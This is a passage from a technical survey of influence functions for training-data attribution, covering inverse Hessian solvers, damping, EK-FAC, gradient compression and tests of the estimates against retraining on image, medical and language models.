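Each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - H$, so the error halves when $H = 0.5$. When $H = 2.5$, it changes sign and grows by half, and the values swing ever more widely around 0.4. Multiplying the loss by a small enough constant prevents this. A factor of 0.2 reduces the curvature from 2.5 to 0.5, the recursion converges to 2, and multiplying by 0.2 again gives 0.4. Agarwal and colleagues assume the loss is already scaled so that no training point's curvature exceeds 1. For a linear model with bounded inputs, a bound on the curvature is easy to work out. Otherwise, Koh and Liang adjust the factor until the series converges.

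Papers on these solvers usually average the Hessian over the training points, using $\bar H = H/n$ in place of $H$. Solving with $\bar H$ and dividing the result by $n$ gives the same $H^{-1}v$.

The second derivatives on one randomly drawn training point equal $\bar H$ on average, so each step can use a single new point instead of the full dataset. Because the draws are independent, the result is still correct on average, but one run is noisy. For example, if half the points have curvature 0.2 and the other half 0.8, with $v = 1$, a run that has reached the right answer, 2, moves to 2.6 or 1.4 at the next step, depending on the draw. Koh and Liang therefore run the recursion $r$ times for $t$ steps each and average the results. Scoring all training points for one test point then takes on the order of $np + rtp$ operations, where the first term is for the training gradients and the second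 is for the recursion.

On the digit model, Koh and Liang used $r = 10$ runs of $t = 5{,}000$ draws each. This gives 50,000 draws from 55,000 images, so some images were never used. By a rough count, the estimate takes 0.8 billion operations, compared with 3.9 trillion for the direct method. Even a single run found the most influential points, though with more noise.

The number of steps the recursion needs depends on $\kappa$, the largest curvature of any single point's loss divided by the smallest curvature of the average loss. The convergence guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues requires at least $2\kappa\ln(4\kappa)$ steps, which is about 1,200 for $\kappa = 100$ and 16,600 for $\kappa = 1{,}000$. On neural networks the recursion often needs thousands of steps, and it must be rerun for every test point.

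### Damping

The Hessian of a neural network usually has some zero or negative eigenvalues. The inverse may then not exist, and with a negative eigenvalue a solver that works by minimizing a quadratic function diverges. The common remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\gamma$ to every eigenvalue by replacing $\bar H^{-1}$ with $(\bar H + \gamma I)^{-1}$. Koh and Liang used $\gamma = 0.01$ for a small convolutional network whose training had not converged.

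Damping shrinks the inverse most in directions with small eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, setting $\gamma = 0.01$ changes the first inverse from 1 to 0.99 and the second from 100 to 50. In the spam filter, the first direction could be the weight of "invoice" and the second that of the rare word "escrow". Damping therefore shrinks the estimated effect most in rare directions, where removing a single point matters most. With $\gamma = 1$, the two inverses would be 0.5 and 0.99, and most of the difference that the Hessian makes would be gone. Damping must also exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue, or some inverses will remain negative. For example, with $\gamma = 0.01$, an eigenvalue of −0.02 gives an inverse of −100. Damping also changes what the estimate measures, because it amounts to a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.

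Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, studied directions in which the curvature far exceeds the damping. With damping $\gamma$, the inverse multiplies the part of a gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$ by $1/(h + \gamma)$. They used $\gamma = 5$ on OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters whose largest eigenvalue is about 780. The multiplier for the steepest direction is therefore about 0.6% of the multiplier for a perfectly flat one.

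They guess that the steep directions reflect what all text shares, such as sentence structure, and that the flat ones reflect more specific content. To test this, they had another language model write ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, then compared all twenty by gradient similarity and by influence. Unrelated sentences generally looked less alike by influence, which made the paraphrases stand out. They compare this to how search engines give less weight to words that occur in every document. Twenty sentences are a small sample, and the test does not show what any single direction encodes.

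*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping the recursion early, after $J$ steps with scaling factor $\alpha$, acts roughly like adding extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and no other damping, the recursion is practically finished after ten terms along a direction with curvature 0.5. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, where the true inverse is 1,000, the estimate is only 95 after a hundred terms and 632 after a thousand. An experimenter who stops because the estimate looks stable may therefore add more damping this way than they set deliberately.

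### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

Negative eigenvalues come from one identifiable part of the Hessian. Consider a model with one parameter and one output $u(\theta)$, and a loss $\phi(u)$ that is convex in the output. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss in the parameter is

$$\phi''(u)\,u'(\theta)^2 + \phi'(u)\,u''(\theta).$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be, because it depends on the curvature of the model's output as a function of the parameter. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the first term. For example, suppose the output is $u = \theta^2$, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(u - 4)^2$, and $\theta = 1$. The first term is 4 and the second is −6, so the true curvature is −2, while the Gauss-Newton curvature is 4.

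The dropped term vanishes if the output is a linear function of the parameters, so for logistic regression the Gauss-Newton Hessian is exact. The term is also small if the model fits every example almost perfectly, because $\phi'(u)$ is then close to zero. Very wide networks are nearly linear in their parameters. In an ordinary network that is still making mistakes, the Gauss-Newton Hessian can differ a lot from the true Hessian. Its advantage is that adding any positive damping makes it invertible.

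For models that output probabilities, including language models, the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a label sampled from the model's own predictions. Grosse and colleagues warn that using the actual training labels gives a different matrix with less favourable properties.

### Choosing the settings

The stochastic recursion gained a poor reputation on neural networks, partly because it was unclear how to choose the scaling factor, the number of steps and the number of examples drawn per step (the batch size). Klochkov and Liu derive all three from properties of the Gauss-Newton Hessian. They use the fact that the recursion is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, applied to the quadratic function that the conjugate gradient method minimizes. The scaling factor is the step size, and in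 theory it should be one divided by the sum of the largest eigenvalue and the damping.

The batch size matters more than earlier users had assumed. If one point in ten has curvature 5 and the rest have none, the average curvature is 0.5 and the full-data recursion converges. With one point per step, the error stays the same nine times out of ten and is multiplied by −4 the tenth time. The average of very many runs still converges, because the average factor is 0.5, but the average squared error grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step, so individual runs diverge. With ten points per step, the average squared error roughly halves each time. Klochkov and Liu's rule is that the batch size should be at least about twice the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues divided by the largest.

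Both quantities can be estimated from Hessian-vector products alone. With damping of 5, the rule gives a scaling factor of 0.003, batches of 100 images and 150 steps for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion, it gives 0.0002, 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 2,000 steps. A single text passage usually contains more than 200 tokens. In a test on ResNet-18, batches of 100 or 200 images reached stable influence scores sooner than batches of 10, even though the small-batch scores were averaged over ten runs. The code for the method runs on 7-billion-parameter models with four graphics processors. The step counts are modest because the damping is heavy, and by the same rule a tenth of the damping would take ten times as many steps.

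### EK-FAC: a Hessian in small pieces

Grosse and colleagues wanted to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, for which thousands of steps per query would take too much computation. They replaced the Gauss-Newton Hessian with a simplified matrix that is easy to invert. This simplification, K-FAC, comes from research on faster training, and EK-FAC is a corrected version of it.

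K-FAC first sets to zero every entry of the Hessian that links parameters in different layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has a trillion entries. For one example, the gradient for the weight between input $a$ and output $b$ is the activation of $a$ times the gradient of the loss at $b$. Each entry of the block is the average, over the data, of a product of two such weight gradients. To shrink the block, K-FAC averages the activation parts and the output parts separately, as if the two were independent. This gives two matrices with a million entries each, and inverting both is enough to invert the block.

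K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and the activation and the output slope are both 1 on the same tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of their squared product, 0.1. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared activation by the average squared slope and gets 0.01, which makes the inverse ten times too large. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients, so it recovers 0.1 in this example. In a real layer the directions may also be wrong, and EK-FAC cannot correct them.

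Once computed, the pieces of the EK-FAC approximation can be reused for every query. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the stochastic recursion and much faster. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers and searched only part of the training text.

### How much does a better solve help?

A more accurate inverse may not give better attribution, since the influence function is itself an approximation. Two studies from 2025 tested this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the training data, each typically containing half of it. For each subset they add up the influence scores of its points, and the LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs.

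In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks whose full Hessian was small enough to invert, using 1,617 tiny images of digits. They simplified the Hessian one stage at a time, with about 5,000 retraining runs per setting. Less accurate approximations generally gave worse attributions, with the exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton version ranking highest, followed by the version without links between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

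However, the size of the matrix error was a poor guide to the loss in LDS. In an eight-layer network after 10 passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version caused under 4% of the total matrix error but 72% of the total loss in LDS. After 1,000 passes, when the network fitted its data well, the same replacement caused only 5% of the loss. Removing the links between layers then caused the most loss, 47%, but only 8% of the matrix error. Dropping the eigenvalue correction, which reduces EK-FAC to K-FAC, caused another 39% of the loss. The correction may matter less elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues, who computed K-FAC on compressed gradients of language models, saw no clear improvement from it and left it out.

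Hong and colleagues inverted their matrices without damping and ignored every direction with curvature below 0.0001. They did not vary that cutoff, but results from Wang and colleagues suggest that it could matter. Wang and colleagues found on two image datasets that the LDS dropped markedly when they left out directions with curvature below a chosen threshold. The stochastic recursion also reaches these flat directions last.

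Their method, ASTRA, uses the EK-FAC inverse to rescale each step of the recursion so that steep and flat directions converge at similar speeds. Suppose the true curvatures are 1 and 0.001, and EK-FAC estimates them as 1.2 and 0.0008. After rescaling, the curvatures become 0.83 and 1.25, and the error in both directions shrinks at least fourfold per step. The first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The same scaling factor worked for ASTRA on all four datasets used to compare the solvers' progress, while the best factor for the plain recursion ranged from 0.01 to 1.

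ASTRA beat EK-FAC in almost all of their settings, with an LDS of around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the scores over several networks trained from different random starts often raised this to 0.6. The gap between the methods was largest for a convolutional network on small photographs, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25, probably because EK-FAC needs further independence assumptions for convolutional layers. Some earlier comparisons had found that influence functions computed with the plain recursion did worse than simple products of gradients. These results suggest that this was partly because the solves were unfinished. However, an LDS of 0.6 with a careful solver still leaves a good deal of error that no solver can remove.

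### Compressed gradients

With EK-FAC, the solve takes little compute, but each batch of queries still requires a pass over the training data. Repeating that pass is impractical for a language model with many users, and so is storing every training gradient, since each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters.

TRAK, a method from 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to $D$ entries. Such projections approximately preserve dot products, so TRAK can compute influence from the short vectors, using a $D \times D$ Hessian that is small enough to invert. But the random matrix is itself enormous. LoGra and TrackStar avoid it by arranging a layer's gradient as a table, with a row for each output and a column for each input, and shrinking the rows and columns separately. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, a layer with 768 inputs and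 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights. Shrinking each side eightfold leaves a table of 384 by 96, or 36,864 numbers. The two small projection matrices have 1.3 million entries together, while a single large one would have 87 billion.

Projection discards the part of a gradient outside the $D$ chosen directions. A larger $D$ keeps more of the gradient but increases both the storage for the gradients and the size of the Hessian. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It approximates each shortened table as one column multiplied by one row, or as a sum of a few such products. A single product replaces 36,864 numbers with 480. For the Hessian, it keeps only the strongest directions in the training gradients and gives all the others a curvature of zero plus damping, so differences in curvature among them are lost.

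The comparison of the methods used GPT-2 small, with 487 queries and about 233,000 training passages. The table shows each method's attribution quality, storage and time to answer all the queries.

| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradients, no Hessian | 0.06 | 575 | 3.5 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 | 4 minutes |
| LoGra, small $D$ | 0.14 | 36 | 16 seconds |
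| LoGra, large $D$ | 0.31 | 575 | 3.5 minutes |
| LoRIF, compact | 0.14 | 4 | 3 seconds |
| LoRIF, large | 0.34 | 511 | 5 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 | 20 hours |

The first row and the large LoGra run use gradients shortened by the same factor, and the LDS is five times higher with the Hessian than without it. EK-FAC scores best because it uses full gradients, but it has to recompute all of them. With LoGra at large $D$, reading the stored gradients from disk takes 96% of the answering time, which is why shrinking them speeds up the answers so much.

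Li, Le and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They could not retrain a model of that size to measure the LDS, so they measured how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the target answer. LoRIF did 2.2 times as well as LoGra by that measure and used less storage. Building the index still takes a full gradient pass over the examples, and they have not tried LoRIF on a complete pretraining dataset.

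## Koh and Liang's tests on single points and their case studies

The extrapolation to complete removal of a training point may fail even with an accurate solver, so Koh and Liang compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes after leave-one-out retraining. They did this for a logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions of the derivation, and for two models that violate them. They also used influence scores to explain why several classifiers behaved as they did.

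### Logistic regression on digits

For the logistic regression, a ten-class digit model, Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model got wrong and computed the predicted effect of each of the 55,000 training images on the loss on that image. They then took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects in either direction and retrained the model without each one in turn.

Predicted and actual effects matched closely when Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients to solve for the inverse Hessian-vector product. The stochastic recursion, with ten runs of 5,000 draws each, was also accurate. Both methods gave estimates that were about the right size and in about the right order. The theory implies this, because one image in 55,000 supplies little of the curvature in most directions, whereas the 10 in the four-number example supplied a quarter of it.

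Using a misclassified test image makes the check easier. In the two-label formula, every predicted effect is multiplied by the probability the model gives the wrong label on the test point. If the model is 99% sure of the right label, all the effects shrink by a factor of about a hundred, and small numerical errors in retraining can swamp them. Koh and Liang wrote that the same trend held beyond the one image they plotted.

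### A small network that had not converged

The second model was a convolutional network, a neural network that slides small filters across an image. It had 2,616 parameters, and Koh and Liang trained it on a tenth of the MNIST images for 500,000 steps. It had not reached a minimum, since another 500,000 steps, each using the whole training set, cut the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, and measured the change in test loss. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, so a straight line accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the actual changes.

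Koh and Liang give an argument for why the estimates can survive unfinished training. Let $G$ be the gradient of the total loss where training stopped, which is no longer zero. If the model takes one Newton step after losing the point $z$, its parameters move by roughly

$$-H^{-1}G + H^{-1}g.$$

The first term is the change in the model that further training would produce, and it is the same whichever point is removed. The second is the influence function's estimate for $z$. To a first approximation, the unfinished training therefore shifts all the actual effects by the same constant, which leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged. This argument requires the parameters to be close to a minimum.

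The four-number example shows how large the constant can be. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, but suppose training had stopped at 5. Retraining without the 10 would take the parameter to 2, an apparent effect of −3, but −1 of that comes from finishing the original training. Retraining without the 1 would leave the parameter at 5, the mean of 2, 3 and 10, so the 1 would seem to have no effect, although removing it raises the mean by 1. Bae and colleagues therefore regard the extra training as a nuisance in the retraining check, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect.

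### Smoothing the hinge loss

The third model was a linear support vector machine, trained to tell 1s from 7s. It gives each training point a score $s$, which is positive if the point is on the correct side of the boundary and grows with the distance from it. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, is zero for scores above 1 and rises linearly as the score falls below 1. Koh and Liang first applied the formula with the derivatives set to zero at $s = 1$, where the loss has no derivative. The estimates greatly exaggerated the effects of removing training points.

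The hinge loss is linear on either side of its kink, so it adds nothing to the Hessian there, and the only curvature in the calculation comes from the penalty. The formula therefore does not reflect that a point just below the kink would stop mattering after a tiny move past it.

In an invented example, a model has one weight $w$, three identical training points that each have the score $s = w$, and the penalty $w^2/2$. The total loss is lowest at $w = 1$, at the kink, and it is still lowest there after one of the three points is removed, so the actual effect on $w$ is zero. But if training stops slightly below 1, each point has a gradient of −1 and the Hessian is 1, from the penalty alone, so the formula predicts that removing one point moves $w$ from 1 to 0.

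Koh and Liang replaced the hinge, for the influence calculation only, with the smooth curve

$$t \log\left(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\right),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. The curve bends sharply near $s = 1$, with a second derivative of $1/(4t)$ at that point, and is almost straight elsewhere. With $t = 0.001$ the curvature there is 250. In the invented model, the three points together now add a curvature of about 667 and each has a gradient of about −1/3, so the predicted move is −0.0005 instead of −1.

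On the real digits, Koh and Liang kept the weights trained with the ordinary hinge but computed influence with the smoothed one. They compared the results with retraining on the ordinary hinge for the 100 most influential training points. The Pearson correlation was 0.95 at $t = 0.001$ and 0.91 at $t = 0.1$, though it falls further if $t$ is too large. They took this as a sign that people could train a model with kinks and smooth them only when calculating influence. Many neural networks have such kinks because they use ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They did not test this idea with their small convolutional network, which used tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLUs.

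### Limits of the retraining checks

In all three checks, Koh and Liang chose the training points by their predicted effects. For the logistic regression, they chose 500 of 55,000 images, fewer than 1%. The checks are therefore stronger evidence that points with large predicted effects really do matter than that the method finds every influential point. They would miss a point with a large actual effect and a small predicted one, because nobody retrained the model without it.

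Selecting points by absolute size can also raise the correlation, because it leaves out the middle of the range, where a gap in the estimates would be hardest to see. Suppose four points have predicted effects of −3, −2, 2 and 3 and actual effects of −2, −3, 3 and 2. The formula orders both the harmful pair and the helpful pair wrongly, but the Pearson correlation is still 0.92 because every predicted sign is correct.

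Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on a network of nearly the same size, also trained on a tenth of MNIST. They compared the 100 highest-scoring training images with 100 from around the 30th percentile. With a penalty on the weights, the estimates for the top images correlated well with retraining, as Koh and Liang had found. The correlation was markedly lower for the lower-ranked images, perhaps because their effects are small and vary little from one image to the next. Without the penalty, the estimates were poor for both groups. Results also depended on the test image, and even for the top images with the penalty, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. So 0.86 looks like a fair result for favorable conditions, and one test image is too few to judge the method by.

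Koh and Liang kept the network small because they had to retrain it many times. It had 2,616 parameters, a third as many as the logistic regression and about half the number of training images. Most modern networks have far more parameters, and Basu and colleagues, among others, found much weaker agreement in deeper networks.

Koh and Liang also did not retrain the network from scratch. Each run began at the parameters of the full model and lasted 6% as long as the original training. The starting point makes no difference for the logistic regression, which has a single minimum. But a network will probably settle near where it began, where the influence function's approximation applies, so the design favors agreement between the influence estimates and the retraining results. Basu and colleagues compared this shortcut with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, which makes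 the problem less of a concern for small networks. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) are more skeptical of the shortcut in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. When they removed a point from a network with 128 hidden units and resumed training, the test loss jumped sharply, which they interpreted as the model leaving the minimum it had settled in. They think this way of checking influence functions may cause some of the poor results that others have blamed on the functions themselves.

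### Same answer, different training images

The first case study compares two classifiers that tell dogs from fish. Koh and Liang took 900 training photographs of each animal from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled images. One classifier was Inception v3, then a leading image network, with every layer frozen except the last. Retraining only that layer is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression to the features that the frozen layers compute. This classifier labeled 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. The other was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which classifies a new image by its distance from the training images, giving less weight to those farther away.

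Koh and Liang chose a photograph of a fish that both Inception and the support vector machine classified correctly, and computed the influence of every training image on it, using the smoothed hinge for the support vector machine. For that model, influence fell as the distance between the images' raw pixels grew, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt, so the model behaved much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. For Inception, pixel distance predicted influence much less well. The two training images that most helped Inception had the same distinctive clownfish markings as the test image, while the two that most helped the support vector machine resembled it only superficially.

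Some of the training images that most helped Inception classify a test image of a fish were images of dogs. The formula for logistic regression shows how this can happen. When the training and test labels differ, the first factor is −1, so the training image helps if the last factor, $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$, is also negative. Learning that images with certain features are dogs changes the weights so that images with the opposite features look more like fish. The helpful dogs were very different from the test fish in the network's features.

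Both models classified the photograph correctly, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed this difference between them. However, the interpretation of the clownfish markings is based on only two pictures for one test image. For Inception, the calculation also covers only the 1,800 photographs that trained the last layer, not the data that trained the frozen layers. If the network can recognize a clownfish, that ability may well come from the earlier data.

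### Four children in a hospital dataset

In the second case study, Koh and Liang deliberately introduced a fault into the training data. They used records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, each described by 127 features such as age, length of stay and test results. A logistic regression predicted whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The training data contained 24 children under 10, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

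Inspecting the model's weights is a common way to look for such a fault, but it failed here because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then took a random child whom the model had misclassified and ranked the training patients by their influence on that prediction. The four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The one who had not been readmitted helped the prediction, and the other three hurt it. The formula for altered inputs also showed that the feature marking a child accounted for a significant part of these effects.

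The weight for being a child depends on only four patients and the penalty, which makes it similar to the weight for the rare word "escrow" in the spam filter. The size of a weight does not show how few patients it depends on.

Koh and Liang found the cause more easily than a developer would in practice, because they knew where the fault lay and chose to explain a prediction for a child. A gap of 30 to 1 is hard to overlook once someone asks about the right patient. On the version of the data that Koh and colleagues used two years later, however, a logistic regression was wrong about 32% of test patients, and a developer who did not suspect the age group would have had to pick a child out of all those errors.

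### Finding flipped labels

Koh and Liang's last case study does not start from a prediction at all. They wanted to find labeling mistakes in the training set without using any test data, so they scored each training point by its influence on its own loss. This self-influence is

$$g^\top H^{-1} g,$$

the estimated rise in the loss on a point if the model had to do without it. It cannot be negative when $H$ is positive definite. A mislabeled point tends to score high because the other data pull the model away from its label, so the model fits it, if at all, only because the point is there. Clean examples, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* explains, usually have support from the rest of the data and score low.

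The experiment used 4,147 training emails and 1,035 test emails from the Enron spam dataset, and a logistic regression on their words. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails. They then simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects any flipped label. Checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels and restored the test accuracy sooner than checking in order of training loss or at random. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

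The comparison with training loss is the most interesting because a high loss is the obvious sign of a wrong label. For logistic regression, self-influence is $p^2 \, x^\top H^{-1} x$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label opposite the recorded one. The factor $x^\top H^{-1} x$ is large for emails with unusual words. The two emails below are invented examples.

| Email | Probability of recorded label | Training loss | $x^\top H^{-1}x$ | Self-influence |
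|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 40% | 0.92 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Rare words | 60% | 0.51 | 3 | 0.48 |

Ranking by loss puts the email with common words first. But the model may give the other email's label a probability of 60% only because that email was nearly alone in setting the weights of its rare words. If the label is wrong, the model has partly learned the mistake, which lowers the email's loss and makes it harder to find by sorting by loss. Self-influence accounts for that email's effect on its own prediction and ranks it first.

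Others have since adopted the score widely. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) calls it the seminal signal for detecting mislabeled samples, and contrasts it with scores that measure influence on a separate validation set, which work only if that set's labels are clean. How well it works depends on the model and the data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), it caught over 90% of the flipped labels on MNIST with less than 1% false positives. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, mislabeled images scored higher on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labeled images. The paper suggests this was due to the small amount of training data, the complexity of the model and a Hessian restricted to the last layer.

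*f-INE* (2025) proposes a method that allows for randomness in training, and repeated the flipped-label test with a small neural network and wrong labels on 20% of MNIST. Its method found 3.83% more of the wrong labels on average than influence functions did, and did about as well as TracIn, which tracks changes in the loss through copies of the model saved during training. Influence functions did better than TRAK, the random-projection method. These margins are small, so for cleaning labels, the choice among the top methods may matter less than ranking the training points at all.

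All these experiments used labels that researchers had flipped, mostly at random. Human mistakes are probably less random, since annotators tend to confuse the same kinds of example. If fifty emails carry the same wrong label for the same reason, the model can still learn that label from the other forty-nine when one is removed, so each email's self-influence may look as low as that of a correctly labeled one. Success at finding flipped labels is also only indirect evidence that the influence estimates are accurate, because a score can rank wrong labels first without predicting the result of retraining.

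Koh and Liang also used influence scores to show that small changes to training data can make an otherwise accurate model fail on chosen inputs.

### From one patient to a whole hospital

Each of these tests covers one training point at a time, but several of the problems involve groups. The hospital model went wrong because of three children together. A simpler model that just predicts the readmission rate among the children it has seen would predict 75%, since three of the four were readmitted. Removing one of those three lowers the rate to 67%, a change of about 8 points, and three such changes add up to 25 points. Removing all three at once leaves only the child who was not readmitted, so the rate falls by 75 points, to zero.

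At the end of their paper, Koh and Liang noted that influence functions measure local changes and depend on the model not changing too much. They recognized that a developer might well want to ask about larger changes, such as "how does a subpopulation of patients from this hospital affect the model?", and left this as an open question.

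## What the estimate measures in a neural network

A group's predicted effect is the sum of its members' predicted effects, so interpreting it depends on what the estimate for one training point means. For logistic regression, that estimate approximates the effect of retraining without that point, but the assumptions behind the derivation don't hold for a neural network, and researchers disagree about what the formula estimates there.

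### Assumptions that fail

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which a neural network's loss usually lacks. A small linear model shows the problem. Suppose it predicts $ax_1 + bx_2$ and has two training points with target 2, the first with inputs $(1, 1)$ and the second with inputs $(1, 0)$. Gradient descent on the squared error from $a = b = 0$ ends at $(2, 0)$, which fits both points exactly. Without the second point, every pair with $a + b = 2$ is a perfect fit. Gradient descent goes to the nearest of these minima, so retraining from $(0, 0)$ ends at $(1, 1)$, while retraining from $(2, 0)$ stays there. For the test input $(0, 1)$, removing the point therefore changes the prediction from 0 to 1 if retraining starts from $(0, 0)$, but leaves it at 0 if retraining starts from $(2, 0)$. The influence function predicts no change, because the original model fits the removed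 point exactly and the gradient of the loss at that point is zero.

Most training runs also stop before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, call full convergence an unrealistic assumption. The result of training also depends on chance, and many networks add randomness with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

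Another obstacle is that the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues too large for ordinary damping to offset. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found an eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet image classifier whose regularisation was only about 0.0001. When they solved for the inverse Hessian-vector product with conjugate gradients, which require positive curvature, the estimates had no predictive power. The conjugate residual method, a related solver without that requirement, gave better results. The choice of solver may therefore explain some reported failures of influence functions.

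Schioppa and colleagues also prove that the formula does not need a unique minimum. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian is invertible, even with some negative eigenvalues, a slightly reweighted loss has exactly one nearby point where its gradient is zero. The influence function gives the rate at which that point moves as the weight changes. But a new training run is not guaranteed to end there.

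### Disagreement with retraining

Basu and colleagues tested how often the estimates match retraining, starting with networks small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. They used the Iris data set, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. After training for 60,000 steps, they removed the most influential sixth of the training points one at a time, continuing training for 7,500 steps after each removal. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with a penalty on the weights and 0.51 without one. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

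They then tested larger networks on two image collections, the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with the penalty, ordered roughly from smallest to deepest.

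| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlations mostly fall with depth, although each is for a single test image. The penalty did not help consistently. Dropping it lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.35 for the small network, but raised it from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

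On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images. Basu and colleagues then trained the network for the same extra time without removing anything. The loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of removing one photograph. They concluded that retraining was an unreliable reference at this scale and suggested removing groups instead.

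Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. But they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for it. With the other layers frozen, this amounts to logistic regression, whose loss is convex however deep the network is, so their design makes depth matter less. Their results cast doubt on depth as the explanation, but larger networks still did badly. When they repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments ten times, only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation.

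### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues looked for the causes of the gap between full retraining and the influence estimate by building a series of models that leads from one to the other. Each model differs from the previous one in only one way, so the distance between consecutive models measures how much that change contributes to the gap.

The series begins with a network retrained from its original random values without the example. The *warm-start gap* comes from starting at the trained parameters instead, as the two-parameter model above shows. The *proximity gap* comes from adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which is what damping amounts to. The *non-convergence gap* comes from replacing the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimise, so that further training alone no longer changes the network. The *linearisation error*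 comes from treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and the loss as quadratic, which turns the solution into the influence formula with a Gauss-Newton Hessian. The *solver error* comes from computing that formula with the stochastic recursion.

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between neighbouring models' outputs on the training data. The outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

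| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Small language model, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

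For the neural networks, almost all the disagreement comes from the first three columns. The linear extrapolation contributes little when only one example is missing. The distances do not measure how well the estimates rank examples, because part of each gap can be a shift that is the same whichever example is removed.

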